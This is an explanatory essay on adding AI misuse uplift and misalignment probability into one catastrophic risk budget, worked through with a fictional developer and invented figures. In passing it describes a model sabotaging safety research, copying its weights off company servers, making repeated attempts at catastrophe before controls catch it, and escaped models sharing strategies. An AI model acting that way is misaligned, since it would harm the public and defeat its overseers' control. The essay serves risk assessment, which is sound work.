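# Adding misuse uplift and misalignment probability in one AI risk budget

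## Why misuse and misalignment are measured differently

Companies that build the most capable AI systems try to estimate how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack or epidemic that kills thousands of people. The danger takes two main forms. In misuse, a person does the harm with the AI system's help, as when a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. In misalignment, the system itself acts against its developer's intentions, such as by sabotaging safety research at the company that runs it. Developers usually state misuse risk as the amount by which a model raises an existing danger, and misalignment risk as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. A company or regulator that wants one limit on catastrophic risk has to combine the two figures.

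### One developer, two figures

Larkfield, a fictional developer, wants to release a new model. Its regulator will allow this only if the risk of catastrophe from the model stays under 0.1% a year. That limit is Larkfield's *risk budget*, the largest total risk a developer or regulator will accept from all threats over a stated period. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating and regulating AI risk, uses the term slightly differently, for limits on what each component of an AI system contributes.

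To show that it stays within the budget, Larkfield writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The safety case covers two *threat models*, which are descriptions of how the system could lead to serious harm. In the first, a small group uses the model to make and release a biological weapon. In the second, the model, which has wide access to Larkfield's own computers, works against the company and causes a catastrophe with no malicious person involved.

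Larkfield's biosecurity staff estimate that the world runs a 0.50% risk of such a biological attack each year without the model, and 0.54% with it. They enter the difference, 0.04 percentage points. The alignment staff enter a 0.03% probability that the model causes a catastrophe of its own accord. (No real estimate lies behind these numbers.)

Only misuse risk needs a subtraction, because criminals and states attacked people long before language models existed. The 0.54% is the *total risk*, the level of risk with the system present, including what would exist without it. Judged on the total, Larkfield would exceed its budget five times over, and so would a company whose products add no risk, because the 0.50% exists regardless of what either sells. The biosecurity staff therefore subtract the risk in a *baseline*, the real or imagined situation against which they measure an increase. The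 remainder is the *marginal risk*.

Measuring misuse by comparison is also more practical, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is too thin to estimate the total risk with much confidence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) points out that comparisons can be informative even while the underlying probabilities stay uncertain. An experimenter can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, then measure how much better the first group does at a task. That improvement over other tools is called *uplift*. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), every biosafety threshold then in use by developers was based on uplift to would-be attackers. Each also required the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves much to the developer's judgement.

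A model that does not exist cannot misbehave, so the baseline for misalignment is zero and the misalignment probability is already the increase in risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates risk without language models and then estimates what the models add, and it notes in passing that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Assuming a zero baseline is safe only if the imagined world without the model contains no other company's AI that might misbehave in the same way.

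Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets different kinds of standards for misuse and misalignment. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer argue that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, which means comparing two levels of danger from people. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, the standard concerns whether the system will act in a certain way at all. The recommended argument is that it will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy also requires an overall risk assessment, so somebody at the company has to weigh the two arguments together.

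### Marginal risk and the dispute over open models

The practice of measuring misuse as an increase in risk comes largely from a debate about open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. A developer cannot recall weights after release, and critics warned that open release would help people make bioweapons, scams and disinformation. Defenders answered that much of this help was already available. In an early policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others asked practitioners to consider the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models or older technologies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the brief.

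*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) states this more fully, with an example from biosecurity. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet. Someone who looks only at the model's answers finds a danger, but may find no added danger after comparing them with a web search.

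Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for settling such disputes. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. After that, the analyst presents evidence of marginal risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. The baseline can be a hypothetical world instead of the status quo. To judge an open release against a restricted one, the analyst would use a world in which the developer offers the same model through a monitored service, and would have to ask how well that service's safeguards work.

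When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each type of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these studies did not demonstrate an increase in risk on their own, though the studies were not necessarily wrong. Their two worked examples reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from open models low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, but open models let non-experts produce images of specific people, and real victims had already come forward. The low rating for vulnerability detection applied to the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such ratings to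 change as models improved.

A footnote in the same paper sets AI takeover aside as speculative and out of scope. Marginal risk analysis thus began as a method for misuse, and the paper that first set it out in full gives no guidance on misalignment. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues report, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, however, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against a baseline.

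### Safety cases and the probability of catastrophe

Larkfield's alignment staff follow the approach in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the safety case, an established tool in several British industries, to advanced AI. The developer must show that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a deployment window (the period for which it has permission to run them) is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. The paper defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

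One weakness of a single threshold is that it treats all catastrophes above the specified size alike. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, modeled on aviation's risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Their outcomes range from tens of deaths to the total disempowerment of humanity. An alternative is to count *expected harm*, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 0.04% chance of 10,000 deaths comes to 4 expected deaths, while a 0.03% chance of a million deaths comes to 300, despite the lower probability.

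To combine threats, the developer breaks the claim that its systems will not cause a catastrophe into narrower claims, such as that no system will copy its own weights out of the company's servers. The result is a tree of claims. The developer can attach a probability to each one and work upwards. Take two bad outcomes, either of which would be a catastrophe. Let *q* be the probability of the first, and *r* the probability of the second in the case where the first does not happen. By the rule that Clymer and colleagues give, the chance of at least one of them is

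$$1 - (1 - q)(1 - r).$$

The product on the right is the chance that neither happens. If two independent outcomes each have a 10% probability, the chance of at least one is 19%, slightly less than their 20% sum, because the sum counts the case where both occur twice. The difference is negligible for probabilities as small as Larkfield's.

The same paper also shows where a figure like the alignment staff's 0.03% might come from. Clymer and colleagues take the extreme case in which a company withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one in a competent attempt to cause a catastrophe. The risk then depends only on the probability that there is any competent attempt during the window and the probability that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. They reject giving each of *n* copies of a model a small independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which would make the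 overall risk 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, in part because developers react to failed attempts.

If attempts are independent, the second quantity is *s*/(*s* + *c*), where *s* is the chance that a given attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that the company catches it. An attempt that neither succeeds nor is caught leads to another try. Suppose Larkfield puts the chance of any competent attempt at 1%, with *s* at 1.5% and *c* at 48.5%. The system then succeeds before it is caught in 3% of cases, so the overall chance of success is 1% times 3%, or 0.03%. Independence is doubtful, as Clymer and colleagues say, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. They suggest allowing the system a generous number of practice attempts before testers measure its success rate.

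Safety cases cover catastrophes from human misuse, from AI systems acting alone, and from a mixture of the two, such as when a system chooses to help a terrorist. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by a developer's AI systems if it occurs and would have been unlikely without those systems' direct involvement. The second condition implies a baseline. This makes no difference when a model goes wrong by itself, but for misuse it excludes attacks that would probably have happened anyway, which is roughly what the biosecurity staff do when they subtract 0.50%. Read literally, the condition removes only that developer's systems from the baseline and leaves its rivals' models in place.

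### Which increase, and from where

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer may accept. Where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, they think the limit should usually refer to marginal risk. They contrast this with cases where AI creates a new risk, such as a rogue AI. Most misuse falls into the first category and most misalignment into the second.

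They add that the developer should state the increase in absolute terms, never as a *relative increase* (a ratio or percentage of the baseline). A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A risk budget needs the absolute figure. Larkfield's 0.04 points are a relative increase of 8%, which can't be compared with a limit of 0.1% a year. On a baseline a hundred times lower, the same 8% would be only 0.0004 points.

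Koessler and colleagues say the right baseline is unclear for many AI risks. One option is a *no-AI baseline*, a world without modern AI systems, often fixed at the technology of a past year. Another is a *present-world baseline*, which includes the systems that other developers already offer, and perhaps the company's own earlier ones. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count the models that competitors are expected to release, each could justify behaving recklessly because it expects the others to. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) described developers' use of baselines as widespread and inconsistent.

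The limit also needs a set time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may suit the business cycle, but the limit would then miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. Because risk estimates are unreliable, they want such limits to inform decisions but not determine them, and they advise companies to rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. Larkfield's regulator applies a strict 0.1% limit, which relies on the estimates more than they advise.

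### Three meanings of "absolute risk"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "absolute". Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" to mean the total amount of risk, as opposed to the marginal part. In this sense, Larkfield's absolute biological risk is 0.54%.

Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" of each threat model and explains the phrase as the risk left over after its mitigations. Safety engineers know this as residual risk. Suppose that Larkfield's model would raise the danger of an attack by 0.20 points if it answered every question, and that filters on dangerous requests cut this to 0.04. The 0.04 is what is left after mitigation. (Elsewhere the same policy speaks of the absolute level of risk that AI systems impose across the whole industry, which is closer to a total.)

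In the advice about sharks and heart attacks, "absolute" means only that the figure is not a ratio, so the increase is given as 0.04 percentage points rather than 8%. The statement that Larkfield's absolute biological risk is 0.04% may therefore be true if it refers to the risk that remains after its filters, or to the increase in percentage points. It is false if it refers to the total risk, which is more than thirteen times as large.

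Larkfield's two entries add up to 0.07%, which is within its budget. But the misuse entry is a difference between two possible worlds, while the misalignment entry is the probability of an event in a single world, and the staff who produced them may have assumed different worlds. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep risk figures comparable across different ways of measuring, and sensitive to risk that builds up across the industry. A developer setting a budget needs to know whether it can add misuse uplift and misalignment probability and compare the sum with one limit, and what common baseline would make that sum consistent.

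## When the two figures can be added

Larkfield's staff can add their two figures if they measure both against the same baseline world. A natural choice is the current world without Larkfield's own system, but still with terrorists, governments, and rival AI companies and their products. Using another baseline, such as a world with no modern AI, would change the numbers, but the same algebra would apply.

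### From two probabilities to one increase

Let *b* be the probability of a misuse catastrophe in the baseline world over one year. Let *d* be the amount the system adds to that probability, and *m* the probability that the system causes a catastrophe of its own accord.

Without the system, the risk is *b*. With it, the probability of a misuse catastrophe is *b* + *d*, and that of a catastrophe from the system itself is *m*. If the two are independent, Clymer and colleagues' rule for combining two outcomes gives the chance of at least one:

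$$1 - (1 - b - d)(1 - m) = b + d + m(1 - b - d).$$

Subtracting the baseline risk *b* leaves the increase:

$$d + m(1 - b - d).$$

The bracket is the chance that no misuse catastrophe happens that year. It appears because the budget concerns the chance of at least one catastrophe, so a misaligned system adds to the risk only in years that would otherwise have been safe. When *b* and *d* are small, the bracket is close to 1 and the increase is close to *d* + *m*.

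With rounder figures than Larkfield's, such as *b* = 1%, *d* = 0.2 percentage points and *m* = 0.1%, the risk with the system is 1 − 0.988 × 0.999, or 1.2988%. That is an increase of 0.2988 points over *b*. Simple addition gives 0.3 points, which is 0.0012 points too high, but nobody can estimate such risks precisely enough for that difference to matter.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule on a smaller scale to a hacker who can enter a network by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They calculate the chance of entry as one minus the chance that both routes fail. To find the harm that AI adds, they subtract the baseline harm from the harm with AI for each type of attack, then sum the differences. This sum covers only misuse, but a misalignment term could be added if it were in the same unit.

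Whether the two catastrophes are independent has a limited effect on the increase. Without assuming independence, the increase is *d* + *m* minus the probability that both happen in the same year. In the example, it is 0.3 points if they never coincide and 0.2 points if the system causes a catastrophe only in years when attackers also succeed. Every other case lies in between, so the simple sum can overstate the increase but never understate it, provided that *d* and *m* are correct.

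That proviso can be hard to satisfy because some catastrophes belong to both categories. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses to help a terrorist. Larkfield's alignment staff leave this case out because they consider only catastrophes with no malicious person involved. If the biosecurity staff also leave it out, because they assume that the model behaves as its developers intended, the sum is too low. If both teams count it, the sum is too high. Larkfield can avoid both errors by assigning each route to catastrophe to one team. *CENTRY* similarly approximates a system's overall risk as the sum of the risks from its data, hardware and model, and uses an agreed procedure to assign any interaction between them to one of the three. The paper presents this as a working allocation and does not claim that the three risks are independent.

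### Why the misalignment figure is already an increase

The misalignment figure needs no subtraction, because its value in a world without Larkfield's system is zero, and *m* − 0 = *m*.

Rival companies' systems may also go wrong, and in the world as it is that risk is above zero. It belongs in the background with *b*, because it remains when Larkfield's system disappears. Call it *r*, and assume that it is independent of the other risks and that Larkfield's system does not change it. The increase then becomes

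$$(1 - r)\,[\,d + m(1 - b - d)\,].$$

When *r* is 1%, the increase in the example falls from 0.2988 to 0.2958 points, so a dangerous rival barely changes how much risk a developer's own misaligned system adds.

This answers a common complaint about marginal risk, which is that it lets AI companies excuse their own risks by pointing to others that are just as careless. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger makes this complaint in a blog post called *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a laboratory that alters viruses to study them and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another one is just as careless, which Krueger says obviously doesn't excuse it. For accidents, calculating marginal risk doesn't excuse it either, because with the other laboratory in the baseline, the first still adds 1% × 99%, or 0.99 percentage points, a month. Williams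 and colleagues make the same point about AI, saying that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double that chance.

The excuse is stronger for misuse. A terrorist who can already get the same help from a rival's model gains little from Larkfield's, so the rival's presence can reduce *d*. Williams and colleagues note that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together.

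Large risks can't simply be added. A reader of Krueger's post replied with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe. The probability that at least one developer builds such an AI is 99.2%, so the probability of extinction is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With only two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds just 2.88 percentage points.

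Yet by symmetry there is a 29.76% chance that the third developer's system is the one that kills everyone. This probability, its *m*, is ten times the increase because one of the other two developers would probably have caused the same disaster if the third had stayed out. Krueger accepted the correction and replied that the simpler calculation is more accurate when risks are smaller. If three developers each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.0998 percentage points, almost its full probability. Addition is therefore safe for risks of the size that a regulator might accept, but not when disaster is already likely.

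A developer can also change *r*. Krueger suggests that an extra competitor may push the others to take more risks. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which would make each harder to control. Either effect would be a further difference between the two worlds that *m* does not include, so the developer would have to estimate it separately and add it to the sum.

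### A limit on the increase or on the total

Suppose a regulator sets a risk budget of 0.5% a year. The developer in the example meets the budget if it limits the increase in risk, which is 0.2988 percentage points, but exceeds it if it limits the total risk, which is 1.2988%.

A limit on the total has to exceed the background before it leaves developers any room. At 1.25%, it would allow this developer an increase of 0.25 points, slightly less than it needs. If the background then rose to 1.2% because of a new terrorist group, the allowance would shrink to 0.05 points, although the developer had changed nothing. (US nuclear regulators look at both the increase and the total.)

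The two kinds of limit also require different evidence. If the true value of *b* is 5% instead of 1%, the total rises to 5.2948%, while the increase falls only slightly, from 0.2988 to 0.2948 percentage points. A developer that can estimate *d* directly can therefore judge the increase without knowing the background well.

### One shared budget or separate ones

Once the two figures are in the same unit, a regulator can set one limit for their sum. It can also divide the budget and limit each figure separately.

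According to Koessler and colleagues, the US aerospace industry used to have three separate risk limits for rocket launches, each 30 in a million, covering explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, the industry replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall allowance hardly changed, since three times 30 is 90. But a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other danger would have failed the old rule but passes the new one.

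A shared budget is particularly attractive for AI because work on one threat can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they think methods without this side effect are possible in principle. For example, a training method might make a system more reliably obedient, including to criminals. Suppose it cuts the misalignment probability *m* from 0.1% to 0.02% and raises the misuse uplift *d* from 0.2 to 0.26 points. The sum falls from 0.30 to 0.28 points, so the world is slightly safer. But if each threat had a separate limit of 0.25 points, the developer could not use the method.

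Separate limits prevent a developer from using the whole budget on a single threat. *CENTRY* requires each component of a system to stay within its own limit, and calls for correction if one exceeds it, even if the sum is still within budget. Standards bodies have methods for combining risks, including weighted sums, but Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk alone. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. A regulator that thinks so can cap each figure as well as the sum.

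### Five conditions for adding

The derivation uses the same baseline, unit, period, severity of harm and set of systems for *d* and *m*. If the two teams differ on any of these, the sum may look reasonable and still be wrong.

The easiest mistake to spot is a mismatch of units. Suppose the biosecurity staff report a "20% uplift", meaning that the system makes an attack 20% more likely than before. Adding this to a misalignment probability of 0.1% gives 20.1%, which isn't the probability of any event. Like Larkfield's 8%, the 20% is a relative increase, so someone must multiply it by the baseline before adding it. With *b* at 1%, it comes to 0.2 percentage points, as in the main example. Any error in *b* then carries over into *d*. This is a problem because *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes a lack of baseline data even for dangers that existed before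 AI. If the 20% comes from an experiment in which volunteers did better at a laboratory task, it isn't yet a change in the probability of an attack.

Risk figures are hard to combine when they cover different periods. Koessler and colleagues point out that aviation sets limits per flight-hour, while nuclear power sets them per reactor-year. The US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that allows three in a million per year. AI developers face a similar problem when one team measures risk per year and the other per model. Suppose *d* is 0.2 points a year, while *m* is 0.1% for each model over its time in service. If a company replaces its model every three months, it uses four models a year, so its yearly misalignment risk is about 0.4%. The correct sum is about 0.6 points,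 which exceeds a 0.5% budget, but adding the two original figures gives only 0.3 and makes the company appear to be within it.

Multiplying up in this way treats each model as an independent risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cautions that someone whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will learn from them, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed than a simple calculation suggests.

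A limit per model is also weak because, as Krueger observes, a company can keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. He suggests limiting the rate at which a developer may add risk, and says he has not seen anyone propose this. A yearly budget for the risk added by all of a company's systems would do roughly that.

A difference in severity thresholds is harder to notice, because a probability looks the same whichever threshold was used. Suppose the biosecurity staff count attacks that kill more than 50 people, while the alignment staff count only disasters that kill more than a million. If the system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that kills more than a million, it may well have a 0.4% chance of causing one that kills more than 50. Using the lower threshold for both risks would then give a sum of about 0.6 percentage points, twice the 0.3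 that the two teams report.

Anterola and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence. They want to relate AI's contribution to SB-53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, which counts property damage from a single incident. Small frauds could add up to more than a billion dollars in a year without any one incident that the law would count, so Anterola and colleagues treat the $500 billion only as a rough guide to scale.

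Regulators may also want the limit to depend on severity. Under a Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Under such a rule, a developer has to add up risks separately at each level of severity. It cannot add a 0.2-point risk of hundreds of deaths to a 0.1% risk of millions and compare the total with a single limit.

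The two figures must also cover the same systems. Suppose a company has three models in use, and its misuse figure covers all three but its misalignment figure covers only the newest. If each model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, the risk from all three is about 0.3%, and adding misuse brings the total to 0.5 points instead of 0.3. But the risks may not be independent. Krueger points out that developers use similar technology, so if one system proves unsafe, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, all three models share a single hidden flaw and fail together, and the probability of a catastrophe stays at 0.1%. Their combined misalignment risk is therefore between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on how much they have in common.

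The two figures must also share a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in stating whether their baseline includes existing AI models. Even a company that settles this question can make the mistake of measuring only one of the figures against its own older model. Suppose the biosecurity staff compare the new model with the one it replaces and find that it adds 0.05 points to the risk of an attack. The alignment staff, as usual, compare it with no model and get 0.1 points, so the sum is 0.15. But the older model had already added 0.15 points of misuse risk, all of which remains with the new model. Compared with a world without the company's system, the misuse figure is 0.2 points and the sum is 0.3. The company could repeat the mistake with each new version and never report the accumulated risk.

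### The background that the sum leaves out

Even when all five conditions hold, *d* + *m* contains no information about the background risk *b*. The sum could be 0.3 points whether the background risk is 1% or 10%.

This matters most when many developers each stay within a limit. Suppose the yearly background risk of catastrophe is 1%, and ten companies like the one in the example each add 0.2 points of misuse risk and an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Each company meets a 0.5% limit on the increase, but together they raise the yearly risk to nearly 4%. Krueger's objection to marginal risk rests partly on this arithmetic, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% between them. The objection doesn't show that any single company's sum is wrong, but a regulator who watches only those sums cannot tell how dangerous the world has become and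 has to track the total separately.

### Risks that the system reduces

The sum usually leaves out something else, which would make it smaller. The same system that helps an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital find and repair it first. Let *g* be the amount by which such defensive use lowers the probability of a misuse catastrophe. That probability is now *b* + *d* − *g*, and the increase becomes

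$$d - g + m(1 - b - d + g).$$

For small risks, this is close to *d* + *m* − *g*. If *g* is 0.15 points, the increase in the example halves to about 0.15 points. If *g* is 0.35 points, the result is about −0.05 points, so the system makes a catastrophe less likely overall.

If *d* is defined as the whole difference between the worlds with and without the system, it already includes *g*. In practice, an experiment that measures how much a model helps would-be attackers leaves defenders out, so its *d* is a gross figure. An analyst can then choose whether to subtract *g*.

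One argument for subtracting it is that marginal risk is supposed to describe how the world changes. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, took defenders into account when they gave vulnerability detection a low rating. Conventional risk management also offers a precedent. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much.

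Ignoring *g* can also lead a developer to make the world more dangerous. Suppose a filter blocks every question about software vulnerabilities. It lowers *d* from 0.2 to 0.12 points, but it also stops most defensive work and lowers *g* from 0.15 to 0.03. The net increase in risk, *d* + *m* − *g*, rises from 0.15 to 0.19 points, but a developer who looks only at *d* + *m* sees a fall from 0.30 to 0.22 and would think the filter had succeeded.

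Koessler and colleagues give a reason to leave benefits out of the risk estimate. They say that in work on risk limits, "risk" typically covers only harm, and benefits are considered when setting the limit. A regulator might choose a limit of 0.5% over 0.3% because it expects AI to help defenders. If developers then subtract *g* before comparing their risk with the limit, they count the same benefit twice.

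They also warn that a limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates, and *g* would be an easy way to do so. To estimate *g*, a company has to predict how many hospitals, utilities and governments will use its system, how quickly they will act on what it finds, and which attacks would otherwise have succeeded. Some of the benefit may also fall outside the year that the budget covers, because an attacker can exploit a flaw on the day the model finds it, while a hospital may take months to install the fix.

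Williams and colleagues note that Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its highest danger threshold, which may incline it to accept weaker safeguards. Other developers measure their own marginal risk against models like Meta's, so they could weaken their safeguards too, relying on a benefit that their own systems might not provide.

The same conditions apply to subtracting a model's defensive benefits from its risk. If defenders could get the same help from a rival's model, most of the reduction in risk would happen anyway, and the developer can claim only the remainder. A fall in ordinary fraud can't offset a risk of mass death. A budget that counts the probability of catastrophe also leaves out some real benefits. For example, a system that speeds up vaccine production may halve the deaths from an attack without changing the chance of one.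 This would reduce expected harm but not the total in the budget.

*g* seems more useful for choosing between versions of a system than for meeting a limit. When a developer decides whether to add the vulnerability filter, the background and most of the uncertain assumptions are the same with or without it, and leaving defence out of the comparison can reverse the answer. But if the developer is asking permission to release the system, a doubtful estimate of *g* could offset a real danger in the total. The developer could report 0.3 points against the budget and state its estimate of *g* separately, so the regulator can consider that estimate when it next reviews the limit.

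## Which baseline both figures should share

A developer can add its two figures if it measures both against the same baseline, whichever one it picks. The choice still matters, because a model can meet a limit against one baseline and exceed it against another. The no-AI baseline is the best candidate for a budget that applies to every developer, although it can misstate one firm's contribution. The present-world baseline shows only what changes if one firm acts alone.

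Two other possible baselines are the technology of a fixed past year and the developer's own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers also compare models with human performance. That comparison measures ability and gives no probability for either threat.

### Two firms and one limit

Suppose that two firms, A and B, offer equally capable models. The yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe is 1.0% with no AI, 1.3% if only one of the models exists, and 1.4% if both do. The second model adds less than the first because most attackers need only one. Each model also has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The regulator allows each firm to add 0.25 percentage points a year. (These numbers are invented, and the sums below ignore products of small probabilities, which would change them by less than 0.01 points.)

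Against the no-AI baseline, A's misuse figure is 1.3 − 1.0, or 0.3 points. Its misalignment figure is the full 0.1 points, because a world without AI has no system that could misbehave. The sum is 0.4 points, so A fails.

The present-world baseline already contains B's model. A's misuse figure is now 1.4 − 1.3, or 0.1 points, and its misalignment figure is still almost exactly 0.1. The sum is 0.2 points, so A passes. B's results are the same because the firms are identical.

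Neither method gives the right total for the two firms. Together, their models raise misuse risk by 0.4 points and misalignment risk by 0.2, for a joint increase of 0.6. Adding the firms' no-AI sums gives 0.8, because both firms count the risk from attackers who could have used either model. Adding their present-world sums gives 0.4, because neither firm counts that risk.

This could mislead a regulator that calculated 0.25 by dividing an industry-wide allowance of 0.5 points between the two firms. On the present-world baseline, both firms pass, but the industry exceeds its allowance by 0.1 points.

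### The Shapley value

The regulator could instead charge each firm for the risk its model added when it was released. If A releases first, it adds 0.4 points, and B then adds 0.2. These charges add up to the correct total of 0.6, but they differ for two identical models, and a firm could halve its charge by letting its rival release first. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes the same problem among charitable donors. A donor who wants all the credit for a project can wait until the other donor has paid, then claim that the last contribution made the difference.

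The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every possible order of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines players joining in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the average amount that it adds to the group already there. If *v*(*S*) is the increase in risk caused by a set of firms *S*, and *P* is the set of firms that arrived before firm *i*, then firm *i*'s share is

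$$\phi_i = E[\,v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\,].$$

Two firms can be counted in only two orders. Firm A adds 0.4 points if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.3.

| Method | Misuse | Misalignment | One firm's sum | Both firms' sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI baseline | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Present-world baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

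All figures are in percentage points. Only the present-world sum meets the 0.25-point limit, and only the Shapley shares add up to the joint increase.

Shapley notes that no other rule for assigning each player a single share satisfies three simple requirements: players who contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and the rule is additive. Additivity means that an analyst can divide the misuse risk and the misalignment risk separately, then add each firm's two shares.

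Epidemiologists use a similar average because a disease can have several causes. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, estimated how much cardiovascular disease was due to each of several risk factors. One of their methods removes the factors from a statistical model in every possible order and averages the results. The Shapley value also appears in research on legal liability. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses it to divide a group's blame, cites work by Ferey and Dehez on cases where the damage one party does depends on what earlier parties did.

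For AI, the main obstacle is the amount of information required. Six developers can be combined in 64 ways, from none to all six, and an analyst would need a risk estimate for each combination, even though only one of them exists. Treating some firms as interchangeable would reduce the number of estimates, but the regulator would then have to defend that assumption to firms whose models differ.

### Harm that counts against nobody

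The present-world baseline works worst when several models could each enable the same harm. Suppose two firms each have a model, and any attacker who can use one can use the other. Misuse risk is 1% with neither model and 1.3% with one or both. Removing either model alone leaves the risk at 1.3%, so each firm's misuse figure is zero, although together they have raised the risk by 0.3 points.

In Sempere's example, ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early language model, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage. Because the other nine would have released it anyway, each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value instead assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

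The problem also arises in traffic research. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures responsibility by how far one road user's actions restrict another's options. When two vehicles accelerate towards a stationary one from opposite sides, each scores zero because the other would have hit the stationary one anyway. The paper recommends a measure of group responsibility for such cases.

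*Responsibility and blame* considers two people whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Under its definition, each thrower's degree of responsibility is one half. The American legal doctrine of joint and several liability can still make one thrower pay for the whole bottle if the other has no money. The no-AI baseline resembles that doctrine because it attributes to A all the harm that A's model could have enabled alone, whether or not B's model would have enabled it too.

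The no-AI baseline can be too strict. When the two firms' models overlap completely, together they add 0.3 points of misuse risk and 0.2 of misalignment risk, which exactly uses up the industry's 0.5-point allowance. Yet on the no-AI baseline each firm's sum is 0.4, so both exceed their limit of 0.25. The Shapley value gives each firm 0.15 for misuse and 0.1 for misalignment, so both meet the limit.

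But Shapley shares shrink as more firms enter. With ten such firms, each one's share of the misuse risk is only 0.03 points, and the sum of its two figures is 0.13. All ten meet the 0.25-point limit, while the joint increase is about 1.3 points, mostly from misalignment. A regulator that wants to cap the total would have to reduce each firm's limit whenever a new firm entered. Sempere also points out that the results depend on how the analyst groups the participants. If A split into two companies with a model each, B's share of the misuse risk would fall from 0.15 points to 0.1, although B had done nothing.

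The no-AI baseline is not always the strictest, either. Williams and colleagues mention that two models with different strengths could do more harm together than either alone. Suppose one is better at planning an attack and the other at carrying it out, so that misuse risk is 1.1% with either model and 1.4% with both. Each firm's sum is then 0.2 points measured against no AI and 0.4 points measured against the present world, which reverses the verdicts. The joint increase is still 0.6 points. A regulator using the no-AI baseline would therefore also need to estimate the joint increase, at least where attackers are likely to combine models.

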